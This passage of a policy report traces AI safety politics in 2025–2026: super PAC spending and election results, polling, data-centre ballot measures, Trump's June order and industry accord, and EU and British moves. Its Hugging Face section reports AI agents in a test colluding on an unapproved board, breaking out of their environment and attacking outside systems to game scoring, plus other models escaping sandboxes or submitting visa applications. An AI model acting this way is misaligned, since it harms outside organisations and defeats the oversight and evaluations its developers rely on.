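| Rogelberg | $19m | $8m | All safety super PACs, and Leading the Future |
| Leading the Future, in The New Republic | $21m | no figure | Five super PACs it links to Anthropic and its allies |

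The sources agree that the AI money against Bores came to $8.1 million. Subtracting that from Sledge's combined figure leaves $13.2 million for Public First, which matches NOTUS. Larsen had pledged another $3.5 million, and smaller groups probably account for most of the rest of Rogelberg's $19 million. By any of these counts, the AI money supporting Bores was at least one and a half times the amount opposing him.

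Lasher won with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second. Retiring congressman Jerry Nadler and Governor Hochul had supported Lasher, and a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg had spent $10 million on him. He had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centres. In his victory speech he told the two AI companies, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you".

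Both sides could take some comfort from the result. Leading the Future had beaten its target, Bores, but Vlasto responded only that the group would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Nathan Calvin of Encode said that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks, and that the backlash had brought him "within a few thousand votes" of winning. Carson had said before the vote that Lasher was very good on AI too and "We win either way." Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, thought both sides had failed, since the industry had not kept a supporter of regulation out of the seat and Public First had not elected a champion.

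If Lasher will vote on AI much as Bores would have, as Carson's remark suggests, Carson's donors spent at least $13 million on a race whose outcome hardly affects the law. The better reason to spend it was to show other legislators that somebody would defend them. A state senator thinking of sponsoring a safety bill now knows that the industry may spend $8 million against her and that its opponents may spend more in reply, but also that Bores lost despite such support.

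There is a little evidence that the threat has not worked. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, campaigned against AI super PAC money and won his June race for the state Senate. But the threat may have deterred other legislators from introducing bills, and nobody can count those.

### The November results

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White and cited by Stan. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the groups' direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

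Leading the Future could have spent more. It had spent $7.4 million on general elections by 26 October and still had $34 million in the bank, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's findings. It finished with about $10 million spent on general elections, mostly in safe seats, and just over $20 million left. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the industry had noticed how unpopular it was. Another, simpler reason may be that a group that wants allies in both parties has little to gain from joining the few races that decide which party controls Congress.

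Leading the Future's candidate lost the competitive race on which the group spent the most. It supported the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate in South Carolina with $4.8 million by Stan's count, or nearly $4.1 million according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". A conservative AI group, Alliance for a Better Future, backed losing Republicans in the Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas Senate races.

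The safety side had losses too. Public First spent $960,000 helping a Republican win a House primary in Alabama, but he lost in November. It did better in Colorado's 8th District, where it spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, who lost to the Democrat Manny Rutinel.

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped them in key races. The party that controls a chamber also controls its committees, which can force companies to hand over documents. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, said technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas", according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026).

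### Why a win rate misleads

After the election, a Fairshake spokesman said the crypto network had backed winners in 86 of its 93 races, or about 92%. White's *Election results* separates the races by how close they were, counting a race as competitive if forecasters rated it a toss-up or leaning to one party. By her count, Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites and 10 of 18 competitive ones. A group with no influence that backed the same 74 favourites and tossed a coin to choose sides in the other 18 races would expect to win nine of those 18, for an overall rate of 90%.

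Fairshake's record looks worse when measured by money instead of races. About half of its $154.5 million went to support losing campaigns. That included most of the $64 million the crypto industry spent in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat two years after Fairshake took credit for unseating him.

White also found that the side backed by crypto and AI money lost nine of the first twelve competitive general elections decided, with $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. This is weaker evidence about AI than it seems, because most of the losing money was in Ohio, where all of it came from crypto.

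The results also cannot show how much difference AI money made. Most Republicans backed by either AI network in the closest races lost, but so did many Republicans without such backing, in a year when Democrats won in Texas and Ohio. *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'* (Gioino, 2026) describes how large donors with no particular interest in AI also did badly. Graham might have lost South Carolina by more without the $4.8 million, or by less if the money had not helped Andrews tie her to data centres.

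Donors also choose their races, so a group's win rate does not measure the effect of its spending. A group that gives to likely winners will have a high win rate, and one that supports struggling candidates will have a low rate even if its advertisements work. To measure the effect, researchers would need similar races in which chance decided who received the money. Polls in New York did not help either. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reports that in March each network gave Transformer a private poll that supported its own account of the race.

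The results weaken the claim that opposing the AI industry ends political careers. This matters for later votes in Congress because the Fairshake model depends on politicians believing that claim. By October, Sam Altman was saying that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### What voters told pollsters

Polls taken during the fight over SB 1047 produced opposite results depending on how the pollster described the bill. National polls in 2025 and 2026 have been much more consistent, even when the question mentions a downside.

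Gallup asked one of the most useful questions in a poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American technology leadership. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo 4.2026* (2026) gives the results by party. Balara (2025) reported a Fox News poll that set caution against speed, and Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, described one that put the industry's best argument directly to voters. *The AI Safety Majority* is by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation and also polled Californians on SB 1047. Verasight asked the most specific questions, in *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026).

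| Poll | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | US adults | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly? | 80% yes, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans |
| Fox News, December 2025 (Balara) | Registered voters | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
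| Change Research, April 2026 (Swartz) | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter regulation, even if the US might lose its lead to China? | A majority in favour |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation? | 78% to 8% for standards |
| Verasight, July 2026 | 1,690 adults | Should the federal government be able to block a risky AI system? | 80% yes |

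The Gallup and Change Research polls provide the best evidence, because respondents who chose regulation had to accept slower progress or a risk of falling behind. In the Verasight poll, four fifths of Americans supported a power to block risky systems, like the one that Newsom had vetoed and Hochul had removed from the RAISE Act. The same poll found that 43% thought rules drafted by the industry would mainly benefit the companies, while 9% thought they would mainly protect the public.

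Even so, voters may not choose candidates based on the issue. In June, Rogelberg reported on a Blue Rose Research survey that asked more than 6,000 people about 39 subjects. It found that AI had risen in importance faster than any other subject but still ranked 29th. A politician who votes against a popular safety bill may therefore lose little support, as Newsom had seen.

It is also hard to tell from the questions which dangers people have in mind. Gallup asked about "AI safety and data security" together, so someone worried only about stolen personal information would answer yes. When pollsters asked about particular effects, people expressed more ordinary worries. In a May 2026 CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,064 adults, most Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In another poll that month, 71% thought AI was developing too fast, and concerns about economic fairness were central,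 according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

### Data centres, jobs and catastrophe

The clearest votes on AI in November were about data centres. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes a count of 41 local measures in ten states to restrict data centre construction. Voters sided against the data centres in 40 of them. Public anger was strong enough to win nearly everywhere opponents got a measure on the ballot. But such votes are most likely to be held where residents are already angry, so the result does not mean that 98% of American towns would vote the same way.

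*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) found that voters were angry about utility bills and pollution, and Fox Business' *Voters reject data center expansion across US* adds land use and local control. Their reasons had little to do with machines escaping human control. In Texas, James Talarico won a Senate seat after calling for an end to the state's tax exemption for data centres, worth $3.3 billion by one estimate. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026), a local organiser said that rural voters resented politicians who closed schools while "giving billions to data centers".

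Altruists benefit from this anger because it makes AI companies' support less valuable to politicians and their opposition less threatening, so a legislator who already favours safety rules can vote for them at lower political risk. If enough towns refuse data centres, the shortage of computing power might also slow the training of frontier models, which some altruists want.

But most measures that would satisfy these voters would do nothing about catastrophic risk. A company that loses a vote on a data centre in one town can build it in the next county or abroad, and it can answer complaints about electricity by paying for a power plant. A tax on data centres or a retraining scheme for dismissed workers may be good policy, but neither would require a developer to test whether its model can help someone make a pathogen. Legislators have limited time, and after acting on electricity bills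 they may feel that they have dealt with AI.

AI regulation also risks becoming a Democratic cause. Gallup found only a nine-point gap between the parties' voters, and both super PAC networks have a Democratic and a Republican arm, but those who campaigned on data centres in Texas were mainly Democrats. If Republican politicians come to see safety rules as part of their opponents' programme, the rules will depend on who wins the next election, as Biden's order did.

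Altruists were in a similar position in 2023, when ChatGPT alarmed the public and altruists had specific proposals ready. In 2026 the public is angrier and the altruists' proposals are better developed, but unions, environmental groups and residents' associations have their own proposals. Those groups also have a stronger claim to speak for the people who voted in November.

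## Government attention returns as a security matter, 2026

Months before the 2026 midterms, the Trump administration had returned to assessing what the newest AI models could do before their public release, a task it had mostly left to companies in 2025. It did so because of hacking, and gave much of the work to intelligence and defence agencies.

### The model Anthropic held back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general sale, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Through a programme named Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organisations access so they could repair their own software first. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but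 could not tell how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice.

Officials could act immediately on the danger Mythos posed. Banks, hospitals and federal agencies were already running flawed software, whereas warnings about pathogens concerned what a model might one day help someone do. Anthropic had also decided alone which organisations could protect themselves first, and a government would normally want a say in that decision.

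In May CAISI signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its predecessor had signed similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, so most leading American developers now had one with the office. That month the Pentagon also announced agreements to run systems from eight AI companies on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

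### The order of 2 June

Trump was due to sign an order on frontier models on 21 May but postponed it, saying he did not like "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, by then his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026). The May draft would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump signed a version with a 30-day review period on 2 June.

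The text of Executive Order 14409 is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its third section set up this procedure:

1. Officials develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying and code-breaking service, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
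2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building qualifies.
3. If the model does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before any "other trusted partners" receive it.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The fourth step would give officials a say in any future effort like Project Glasswing. In the same order, Trump told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with the AI industry for finding and fixing software flaws, and told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. He also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

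Biden's order covered models according to the computation used to train them. Trump's covers them according to their measured ability, which is closer to what Newsom said he wanted when he vetoed SB 1047. But the test measures only hacking ability, so the order would not cover a model that could help somebody make a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers. The threshold is also secret, and a developer has to ask the government whether a model meets it.

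Officials had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that it was final but gave no details, as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported. Companies were to discuss it at the White House the next day.

The public never saw the framework. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 groups asked Trump to publish it, except for any parts that had to stay secret. They warned that rules known only to the largest companies could hurt small and open-source laboratories and "enable regulatory capture". The signatories included Public Citizen, the R Street Institute, which had praised Vance's speech in Paris, and Americans for Prosperity, whose sister foundation had fought Biden's reporting rule. Accelerationists had long warned that safety rules would favour large companies,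 and some of the most vocal opponents of regulation were now making that complaint about a Republican president's voluntary scheme.

The administration also told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. In 2025 the office had published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, including their security weaknesses. The June order still allows officials to share assessments with the developers of the models tested, but state regulators, foreign safety institutes and members of Congress lost a source of evidence that did not come from the companies.

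### Is it licensing in practice?

Trump's order states that nothing in its third section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Yet *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the result as a "de facto" licensing system. Conner pointed out that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

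Unlike a licensing system, this order does not require a company to wait for an official's approval. Officials get at most 30 days, and if they say nothing the developer can go ahead. The order sets no standard for models to meet and no penalty for skipping the procedure. The licensing agency Altman proposed in 2023 would have been much stronger.

The case for calling it licensing depends on what might happen to a company that refused. The federal government buys AI, controls exports and can open investigations, so it can punish a company without a licensing law. It had already punished Anthropic. In February the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that a foreign enemy might exploit, and Anthropic sued. The National's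 *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) observed that a White House committed to deregulation had not hesitated to take "a regulatory approach" to this one company.

Anthropic's dispute was about how the military could use its models, not about refusing a test, but any company deciding whether to "volunteer" a model would remember it. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. The order's ban on licensing limits only what that section authorises, so other federal powers are unchanged. Under a standard clause at the end of the order, a company that felt coerced could not sue to enforce the promise that the scheme was voluntary.

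The public information suggests the scheme is an inspection that is awkward to refuse, which is weaker than a licence. Officials could be using it more forcefully in private. The 28 groups thought it gave the government power "to deny or restrict access for the general public", but outsiders cannot check that while the framework stays secret.

### Hugging Face and the September alarm

In July, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had been communicating on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

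The June order would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident. Its procedure is meant to measure what a hacker could do with a model, shortly before outsiders receive it. No hacker was involved in the incident, and the agents acted during the developer's own tests. Even if AI has no more wish to do harm than a toaster, as Andreessen argued in 2023, the incident required only that the agents have a score to improve and a way out of their test environment.

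Other companies had similar accidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, writes that Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta also disclosed a testing incident. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards.

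Public concern rose sharply in September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter for that month described a surge of attention to AI risk and reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judged current models low-risk. On 29 September, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu (2026) wrote in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the story appeared while Altman was on stage announcing new products.

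### The White House Accord, clause by clause

That same day Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI of every kind, and Trump also signed an order telling federal agencies to use the term. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that Brockman signed for OpenAI and Musk for xAI, while Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia sent their chief executives. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined the voluntary commitments of July 2023, did not sign.

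The accord is one page long, plus signatures. It opens with the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, then lists "four layers of controls and audits". It gave no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed on dates with the White House. Stan (2026) sets these out in full in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. SpaceX took the place of xAI, which it now owns.

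| Layer | What each company promised in September | What it agreed to do in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December; have minimum internal standards by 31 January |
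| Internal team | Empower staff to check that the controls work and that problems get fixed | Form the team by 31 December |
| Outside check | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work as intended | Hire an auditor by 31 December |
| Board oversight | Give an independent committee of directors the reports, and the job of ensuring that problems get fixed | "Aim" to hold a committee meeting by 31 January |

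The clause on internal controls is the broadest. Alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its makers intend, is a term from the altruists' field, and it now appeared in a document Trump had signed. The promise about hacking plainly responds to the summer's accidents. But the clause doesn't name a level of danger at which a company must stop training a model or hold it back. The companies' Seoul promises of 2024 at least required them to define one.

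The promise to have an internal team is the least demanding, because large developers already employ people to do this work. The team's effectiveness depends on whether it can overrule a product manager, but the accord requires only that companies "empower" it. The Times had just reported that executives were ignoring their own staff.

On paper, the outside check goes further than SB 53, which requires no audit. But the auditor would test whether a company's controls operate as the company intended, and a weak control can pass that test. The company picks the auditor, and Stan noted that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The auditor is also due a month before the company must have any standards to audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticised a loophole in the deal and asked who audits the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments, so it would probably benefit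 from stricter rules about who may perform them.

Under the accord, the board committee receives everyone's findings, but neither officials nor the public have a right to see them. Directors have a legal duty to look after the company. That duty will often give them reason to fix a dangerous flaw, but not always to delay a profitable model because of risks that fall mostly on other people.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards as models improve, and they accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Members of Congress could quote that statement against any signatory that later opposed an audit law.

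Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The text supports Amodei's view. It creates no legal duty, but it is more specific than the July 2023 commitments about who inside a company must check what, and journalists can ask about its deadlines in January.

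### A task force with few powers

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor; and Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary who had led the Pentagon's side of the dispute with Anthropic.

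Its first action followed another accident. A State Department spokesman said an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. The task force told companies to report and immediately correct any rogue behaviour by their products. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. The officials warned that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Michael is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

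The administration had frozen Biden's compulsory reporting rule in 2025 and now wanted some of the same information faster. Ferguson's FTC could compel answers, and in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives under its existing authority over unfair or deceptive practices, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify* (2026). That authority lets the FTC punish a company for misleading customers about safety, but not for building a dangerous product if the company is honest about the danger.

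On 15 October the task force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period ending on 12 February 2027. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the three areas the report will cover: attacks on computer systems and vital infrastructure; biological dangers and technologies with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". The officials did not discuss new laws or rules.

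### Refusing to slow down

None of this changed the administration's opposition to slowing AI development. Some heads of AI companies had suggested slowing frontier development to reduce the risk of losing control, and Trump responded with the accord. On the day of the signing, he vowed not to "stifle" the technology and told the companies to police themselves. Vance praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The administration also refused to work with China on safety.

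Those two refusals reinforce each other. The usual objection to slowing down is that China would carry on, and the obvious answer is an agreement under which both countries slow down and can check on each other. A government that rejects such an agreement in advance makes the objection true. Its defenders can reply that China might cheat, and that nobody has a proven way to detect a secret training run. That is a good reason to doubt a treaty, but a poor reason to refuse to share test methods or accident warnings, which would give away little and could help both countries.

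The security framing made this position easier to hold. If the danger is mainly that foreign hackers will get powerful models, American companies should move fast and the NSA should see their work early. But being first offers no protection if developers can't control their own systems, as happened at Hugging Face. By October the task force had "model control" on its list, though the policy on speed was still based on the threat from foreign hackers.

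### The EU and Britain

The EU was moving from writing rules to enforcing them. On 2 August the European Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

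By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. It plans to open formal investigations of both as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on 4 December. The Commission may have trouble making a case, because the break-ins happened while the companies were testing models and some lawyers argue that the AI Act exempts research. If a court agreed, the strongest AI law in force would not cover the incidents that led to its first major investigation of frontier developers. The Commission could still examine whether the companies had managed the risks of models already on sale.

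On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by his office, Burnham warned that the world could be near a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants it to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

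The compact was closer to Bletchley than anything a British prime minister had proposed since 2023, and it put loss of control first. Like Bletchley, it was voluntary. A parliamentary committee had asked in September for a British AI bill, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to the magazine Business Quarter. The compact needs cooperation between the United States and China, which both belong to the G20, and Washington has ruled that out. Britain could have required independent checks at home without waiting for either country.

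### How the attention of 2026 differs from that of 2023

In the United States, the two episodes differ less in the dangers officials worry about than in how they deal with them.

| | Biden's order and what followed it | Trump's measures of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Cyberattacks; biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons; models that deceive or copy themselves; also discrimination, jobs and privacy | Hacking first; then biological and chemical dangers and control of models |
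| What the public can read | The order, its thresholds and the proposed reporting rule | The June order and the accord; not the framework, the threshold or CAISI's findings |
| Legal duties on developers | One compulsory survey and a reporting rule that never became final | No new ones |
| Agencies in charge | Commerce and its standards laboratory | Intelligence, defence, Treasury and cybersecurity agencies |
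| Who had a say | Companies, think tanks including RAND, and anyone who commented on the proposed rule | Mainly the largest companies and their investors |

The right-hand column includes most of the main concerns of altruists, but not those of people who study discrimination or job losses. The bigger loss is that the public can read less. In 2024, researchers who thought 10²⁶ operations was the wrong threshold could argue against it, but now nobody outside a small circle can say whether the NSA's test measures the right thing.

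There is good reason to keep hacking tests secret, because attackers could learn from a published test which abilities to look for, and developers could use it to train models to pass. These reasons do not apply to the framework's basic terms, such as which companies take part and what officials do when a model does badly. The groups that wrote to Trump in September conceded that some secrecy was needed and asked for terms of that kind.

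### Did altruists shape any of it?

Politico reported that RAND staff supplied drafts for Biden's order, but nobody has produced similar evidence for 2026. The available evidence on the June order suggests that other people influenced it. A few calls from Sacks and technology leaders apparently stopped a signing already on the president's schedule, and the revised text had a review period one-third as long as the draft's. Meanwhile, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which shares many of the altruists' aims, was writing letters to ask what the framework contained.

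The government's treatment of Anthropic also counts against the idea that altruists had regained access. Anthropic has closer ties to them than any other large developer does, and Moskovitz was an early investor. Basu called Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman". The Pentagon punished Anthropic for keeping limits on the use of its models, and the official who argued the Pentagon's case later became a vice chair of the task force that oversees it.

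There is indirect evidence that AI safety researchers influenced these events. Anthropic started the sequence of events by withholding Mythos, and a company with no history of worrying about catastrophic risk might have sold the model or kept quiet about it. METR, which published the clearest public account of the Hugging Face attack, grew out of a research group founded by Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI safety researcher. The US institute made Christiano its head of AI safety in 2024, and Britain's hired Geoffrey Irving, who had done safety research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to lead its research. Both helped build the offices that governments later turned to for model testing. The accord also includes outside evaluators and alignment monitoring, which safety researchers had promoted for years. The companies' safety staff, many from the same circles, knew these ideas well.

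There is not yet enough evidence to settle this. Politico published its findings about RAND six weeks after Biden signed his order, but the drafting history of a scheme run partly by intelligence agencies will take longer to emerge. The evidence so far suggests that the administration acted because of a frightening model and a string of accidents, and that the companies and their investors had the most say in how little it would require. Altruists had supplied much of the vocabulary and some of the testers, but they do not appear to have been consulted on the terms.

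## Why governments retreated: the competing explanations

Altruists who want to regain their influence first need to know why they lost it. If the cause was a hostile president, they can wait for his successor, but if it was industry money, waiting will probably make things worse. Participants and observers have offered five explanations, which predict different patterns in where and when governments retreated.

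| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| A change of party in power | Retreat begins when Republicans take office and happens mainly where they govern |
| Industry money and access | Companies get their way whichever party governs, most of all where they spend most |
| Rivalry with China | Retreat follows signs that China is catching up, and governments also become stricter about selling China what it needs |
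| Fading attention | Governments lose interest when no disaster follows the warnings, and regain it after a frightening event |
| Altruists' own choices | Gains won through one party or a few insiders collapse, while gains with broad support survive |

### A change of party

The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to revoke Biden's order, and Trump revoked it on his first day in office. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, argues that Trump's return also changed policy abroad, because allies already at odds with him over tariffs and Ukraine were reluctant to start another dispute over AI. In 2023 the G7 group of rich democracies produced a code of conduct that covered biological threats and self-replicating models, but its leaders' 2025 statement on AI does not contain the word "safety". Kraus adds that some Republicans hear "AI safety" as a euphemism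 for left-wing social policy.

But Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047 while Biden was still president. Britain's government moved left in July 2024, and it was Labour that renamed the AI Safety Institute the Conservatives had founded. France had the same president throughout. Kraus points out that France had proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, then joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules about 18 months later. This reversal came a year before Trump's election, and the difference was that Mistral had been founded in France in the meantime.

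A looser version of the explanation is that new governments discard their predecessors' projects regardless of ideology. This would explain why Labour renamed the institute, although Labour kept its work on catastrophic risk. It does not explain why the Trump administration froze Biden's reporting rule in 2025 and then told companies to report rogue models in 2026.

### Industry money and access

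Many supporters of SB 1047 blamed donors for the veto. The blogger Scott Alexander relayed anonymous accounts from the bill's campaign in Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* and singled out the investor Ron Conway. Conway had given $200,000 to oppose the 2021 attempt to recall Newsom and had helped organise the technology industry against it. He also apparently lobbied against the bill. Alexander produced no evidence of a bargain and admitted he did not fully understand why Conway cared.

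In *Things I learned making the SB 1047 documentary*, Michaël Trazzi describes how points from Andreessen Horowitz's early lobbying reappeared in Fei-Fei Li's criticism of the bill, then in letters from members of Congress, and finally in Pelosi's statement. Andreessen Horowitz was also a lead investor in Li's start-up. The sequence suggests that the arguments came from the firm, but Li and Pelosi may have found them convincing. At a party celebrating the veto, Trazzi met many founders who were sincerely worried about open-source AI.

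Alexander also looked at share prices. The day before the veto, prediction markets gave the bill a 33% chance of becoming law. If investors agreed, the veto should have raised prices by about a third of the damage they expected from the bill. Shares in Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft and the chipmaker TSMC rose by about 0.5% on average, the same as the Nasdaq index. This result rules out only a very large expected loss. If investors had expected the bill to cost these companies 3% of their value, the veto would have added one percentage point, which is easy to miss in ordinary daily trading. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares, so this comparison leaves them out. Still, if the bill's direct cost was small, the companies that fought it probably worried more about the laws that might follow.

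The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium on state laws is the hardest case for this explanation. Leicht, in *The Devil You Know*, offers a way to reconcile the two. He argues that the "tech right", the investors and technologists around Trump, brings the Republican coalition money and expertise but few voters. It therefore wins on obscure subjects and loses on subjects other Republicans care about, such as children or jobs. This would explain both the Senate vote and the phone calls that delayed Trump's June 2026 order, which few voters had heard of. The argument risks being circular, because it is easy to call a subject obscure after the industry has won. A fair test would measure voters' interest before each decision.

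Companies also gain from having so many people watching Congress, because altruists cannot expect to get a costly measure through unnoticed. Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that has since closed. Green-Lowe counted 299 corporate lobbyists and thought they mattered mainly as "pairs of eyes". If each lobbyist independently had just a 1% chance of noticing a particular bill in a given month, the chance that all 299 would miss it would be about 5% after one month and about 1 in 8,000 after three.

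### China and DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones and reportedly cost much less to train. A week later Nvidia's shares suffered record losses. Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and Kraus thinks its release strengthened the incentive to innovate whatever the consequences. Anyone could download R1, so opponents of regulation could argue that restricting American open models would leave developers dependent on Chinese ones. After Vance's Paris speech, From the New World's *Take JD Vance's AI Speech Literally* argued for relying on small companies and open source, citing DeepSeek's progress.

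DeepSeek's R1 model came too late to explain the retreat's most important decisions. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 almost four months before R1's release. Trump revoked Biden's order on the day R1 came out, and signed the replacement before Nvidia's shares fell. R1 could have influenced Vance's speech in February and the action plan in July, but by then the administration had chosen its direction.

A government worried mainly about Chinese progress should also have been strict about selling China chips. Leicht writes that in 2025 Trump's technology advisers "defied pushes for stricter controls on exports to China". Dean Ball, a policy writer who had worked in Trump's White House, told the 80,000 Hours podcast, which has ties to effective altruism, that Trump was more willing than Biden to make a deal with China. Defenders of the exports answer that the United States wins by getting the world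 to build on American technology. That strategy is coherent, but it means officials thought the American lead could survive chip sales to China, which makes it harder to see why they would think quarterly reports on training runs endangered it.

Rivalry was also intense when governments were adopting safety policy. Biden restricted chip exports in October 2022 and signed his executive order on AI a year later. In 2026, fear of foreign hackers helped persuade Trump to bring back government testing. Rivalry can lead governments to more oversight or less, so it does not explain why they chose less in 2025.

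### Fading attention

Interest in a problem may also decline without anyone organising against it. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. Some experts are alarmed, but the public has not noticed the problem.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, which is confident that government can solve the problem.
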